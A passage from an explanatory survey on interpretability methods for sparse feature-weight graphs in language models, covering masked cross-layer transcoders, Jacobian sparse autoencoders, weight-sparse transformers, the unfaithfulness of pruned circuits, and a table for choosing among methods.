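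The transcoder may also add to the density, because a feature that responds to several things needs the connections for all of them. The same may be true of the attention heads.

Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from a model's own MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. A graph of neurons would have far fewer nodes than a graph of a large transcoder's features, and its nodes would be parts of the model itself. However, the result concerns circuit tracing and does not show that the fixed weights between neurons are sparse across all text.

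*Parameter decomposition* splits the model's weights into components, only a few of which matter on any one input. Turner and colleagues point out that this would not eliminate interference either. The components would still interact through the residual stream, so multiplying them together would again produce accidental weights.

### Train a transcoder with few connections

Jacob Drori trained CLTs to depend on few connections from the start, rather than filtering a finished graph. The experiment used the six-layer, 70-million-parameter Pythia model. CLTs replaced the MLP layers and sparse autoencoders replaced the attention outputs, but the attention patterns still came from the original model.

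Every virtual weight has a mask $M_{st}$ that is either 0 or 1. Leaving out some details of attention and normalisation, the target's activation is

$$a_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_s M_{st} V_{st} a_s\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. A mask that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so each one has an underlying number that training can adjust smoothly. The mask is 1 when this number is above a cutoff. A penalty on the masks pushes them towards 0, and training keeps a connection only if it improves the reconstruction enough to pay for itself.

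Each training step runs the replacement twice. In the ordinary run, every feature reads the model's real activations. In the masked run, features receive input only through the connections that the masks allow. The loss rewards good reconstruction in both runs and agreement between them. Without the ordinary run, errors in early layers would disrupt the training of later ones, and the masked replacement might learn to produce the right activations in a different way from the original model.

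In principle, this approach suits interference connections well. Deleting an unused positive weight changes no target's activation, so the penalty can remove it without harming the reconstruction. Deleting a weight that suppresses its target would make the target fire in the wrong places and damage the reconstruction, so training should keep it. (The gradient might reflect this damage only after the mask has removed the weight, because a target that is off passes no gradient.) The result is a fixed graph in which two features are either connected or not, so the reader does not have to choose a cutoff.

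The results were preliminary. Reconstruction improved as the penalty allowed more connections, but it stayed poor even with all of them, partly because errors built up from layer to layer. Drori examined a version with a median of about 100 connections per live feature, and many of its features and connections made sense. One feature responded to capitalised words after "of" and had 169 connections from earlier features. Another of the 12 features inspected had no discernible pattern. Drori doubted that the graph offered much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders would have, but had not compared them. Drori expected clear gains only below about 20 connections per feature.

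Many features died during training. About as many died in ordinary transcoders trained for comparison, so sparse connections were probably not the main cause. However, the masked run had more dead features than the ordinary run.

Memory is a more basic obstacle, because the number of masks grows with the square of the number of features. A CLT of 10 million features would need 47 trillion masks. Drori suggests training without masks at first, then using co-activation to choose perhaps 1,000 candidate connections for each feature. This would leave 10 billion masks, or about 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. But it would have the same fault as co-activation filters, because a suppressing connection whose features never fire together would not become a candidate.

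The choice of units also limits how sparse the graph can be. If a dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals in general, a later feature that responds to animals needs a connection from each of the three, and masks cannot create the missing animal feature.

### Penalise dependence between active features

*Jacobian sparse autoencoders* make a different part of the computation sparse. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output. They then penalise the *Jacobian*, a table that records how much a small change in each input feature would change each output feature:

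$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial a^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial a^{\text{in}}_j}\right|.$$

Here $k$ is the number of features active in each autoencoder and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With 32,000 features on each side, the full table would have about 1 billion entries for every token. Only the entries between active features matter, and with $k = 32$ there are 1,024 of them, which makes the method practical. In one test, training a pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary autoencoder.

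The penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries, with only a slight loss in reconstruction. Farnik and colleagues also tried the method on models with parameters reset to random values. The Jacobians for these models were much less sparse, which suggests that the sparsity partly reflects something the trained model learned rather than just the flexibility of the autoencoders.

However, the method solves a problem that is related to interference in global weight graphs but different from it. It covers the path through one MLP, whereas a virtual weight covers the path along the residual stream from one layer to another. Its table also changes from token to token. Because the penalty doesn't apply to inactive features, it doesn't reduce a large weight between two features that never fire together. The method suits someone who wants to know which input features an MLP uses to compute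 an output feature on a particular token.

### Train the language model with few weights

Changing the language model itself is the most resource-intensive option. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

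These models need no transcoder, because their own neurons and the coordinates of their residual stream serve as the units. Each neuron reads from only a few coordinates and writes to only a few. If one neuron writes to five of 2,000 coordinates and a later neuron reads from five, all chosen at random, the chance that they share a coordinate is about 1.2%. About 98.8% of such pairs therefore have a virtual weight of exactly zero, while almost no pairs in an ordinary model do. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a note on this approach, says that it guarantees sparse interactions with no interference weights. That may be too strong for pairs that share a coordinate, since their virtual weight could still be unhelpful, but there would be few of them to check.

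Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it, replacing everything else with its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same training loss.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head carries the result to the end of the string. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit, so a researcher could read all of them without choosing a task first.

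Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, then checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this description is right, a long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model did make this mistake, which is good evidence that the circuit describes the full model's behaviour as well as the pruned version's.

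Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match frontier models. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Studying a sparse model explains only that model's behaviour, not that of the ordinary dense model someone may want to understand. The researchers tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one with "bridges", trained maps that translate activations between the two, but the results are preliminary.

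More recently, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses an automated pipeline built on language models to test whether people can understand individual weights across the full training distribution, not just on hand-picked tasks. This is closer to what a global graph requires, because a weight can do one thing in a chosen task and something else in other text.

### A small graph can be wrong

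A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the model uses. Drori, who had trained the sparsely connected CLTs, repeated the main experiments on weight-sparse transformers in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026). The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. But several tests suggested that the pruning had changed how the model worked.

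The simplest test was a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes, so the circuit for the nonsense task was harder to find. Even so, pruning could produce a compact circuit for something the model had no reason to have learned.

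Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matched the first person's gender. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the first name, or by using the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must have used something like the first rule. Many of the pruned circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on these sentences, because they had learned the second rule.

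Individual nodes could also change meaning. One node had positive activations on male names in the full model but negative activations on female names in the pruned model.

These results cast doubt on the pruning method rather than on weight-sparse training. Drori also set the deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages. Using averages may be more faithful, but it gave much larger circuits. A commenter on the post recommends deleting random or adversarially chosen subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes. A circuit would fail this test if it works only because the effects of one particular set of deletions cancel out.

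The same risk applies to any filter that searches for a small set of connections with a low loss, including learned masks and learned rankings. A score such as effectiveness is computed for each weight separately, so it is less likely to select sets of deletions whose effects happen to cancel. With any filter, it helps to compare the remaining features' activations with those in the full model, and to test on prompts that differ from the ones used to choose the connections. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies this dependence in models with about 416 million parameters, ranging from fully dense to 90% sparse.

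An unpruned CLT can also misrepresent the original model's computation. In a toy model with a known computation, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that CLTs could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of single-step shortcuts that gave the same behaviour. Removing a shortcut would worsen the CLT's output, so the shortcut would pass as real in a removal test. Filtering can separate useful connections from useless ones within the CLT, but it cannot show whether the original model has the same connections.

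### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on what the graph is for.

| Purpose | Where to start | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one output of a large model | An attribution graph for that prompt | Look for suppressed features by comparing similar prompts |
| Understand one kind of task | The weights among features active on that task | Test the result on prompts outside the original set |
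| See what usually drives a feature | TWERA | Test the strongest negative weights separately |
| Describe many features without a text sample | WeightLens | Expect to miss features that depend on context |
| Find the most important weights in a small model | Effectiveness, then removal tests | Do not assume that every effective weight is helpful |
| Look for weaknesses an attacker could use | The unfiltered graph, tested on unusual inputs | Keep connections that ordinary text never uses |
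| Build a small model whose weights people can read | Weight-sparse training | Check each circuit against the full model |

None of these methods has produced a complete, readable graph of a large language model, and two major research teams have moved away from that kind of goal. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on explaining models' mechanisms fully in terms of interpretable parts and their interactions. Over the past year, he writes, the team has turned towards describing models at other levels of abstraction and towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that their written reasoning does not reveal. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.
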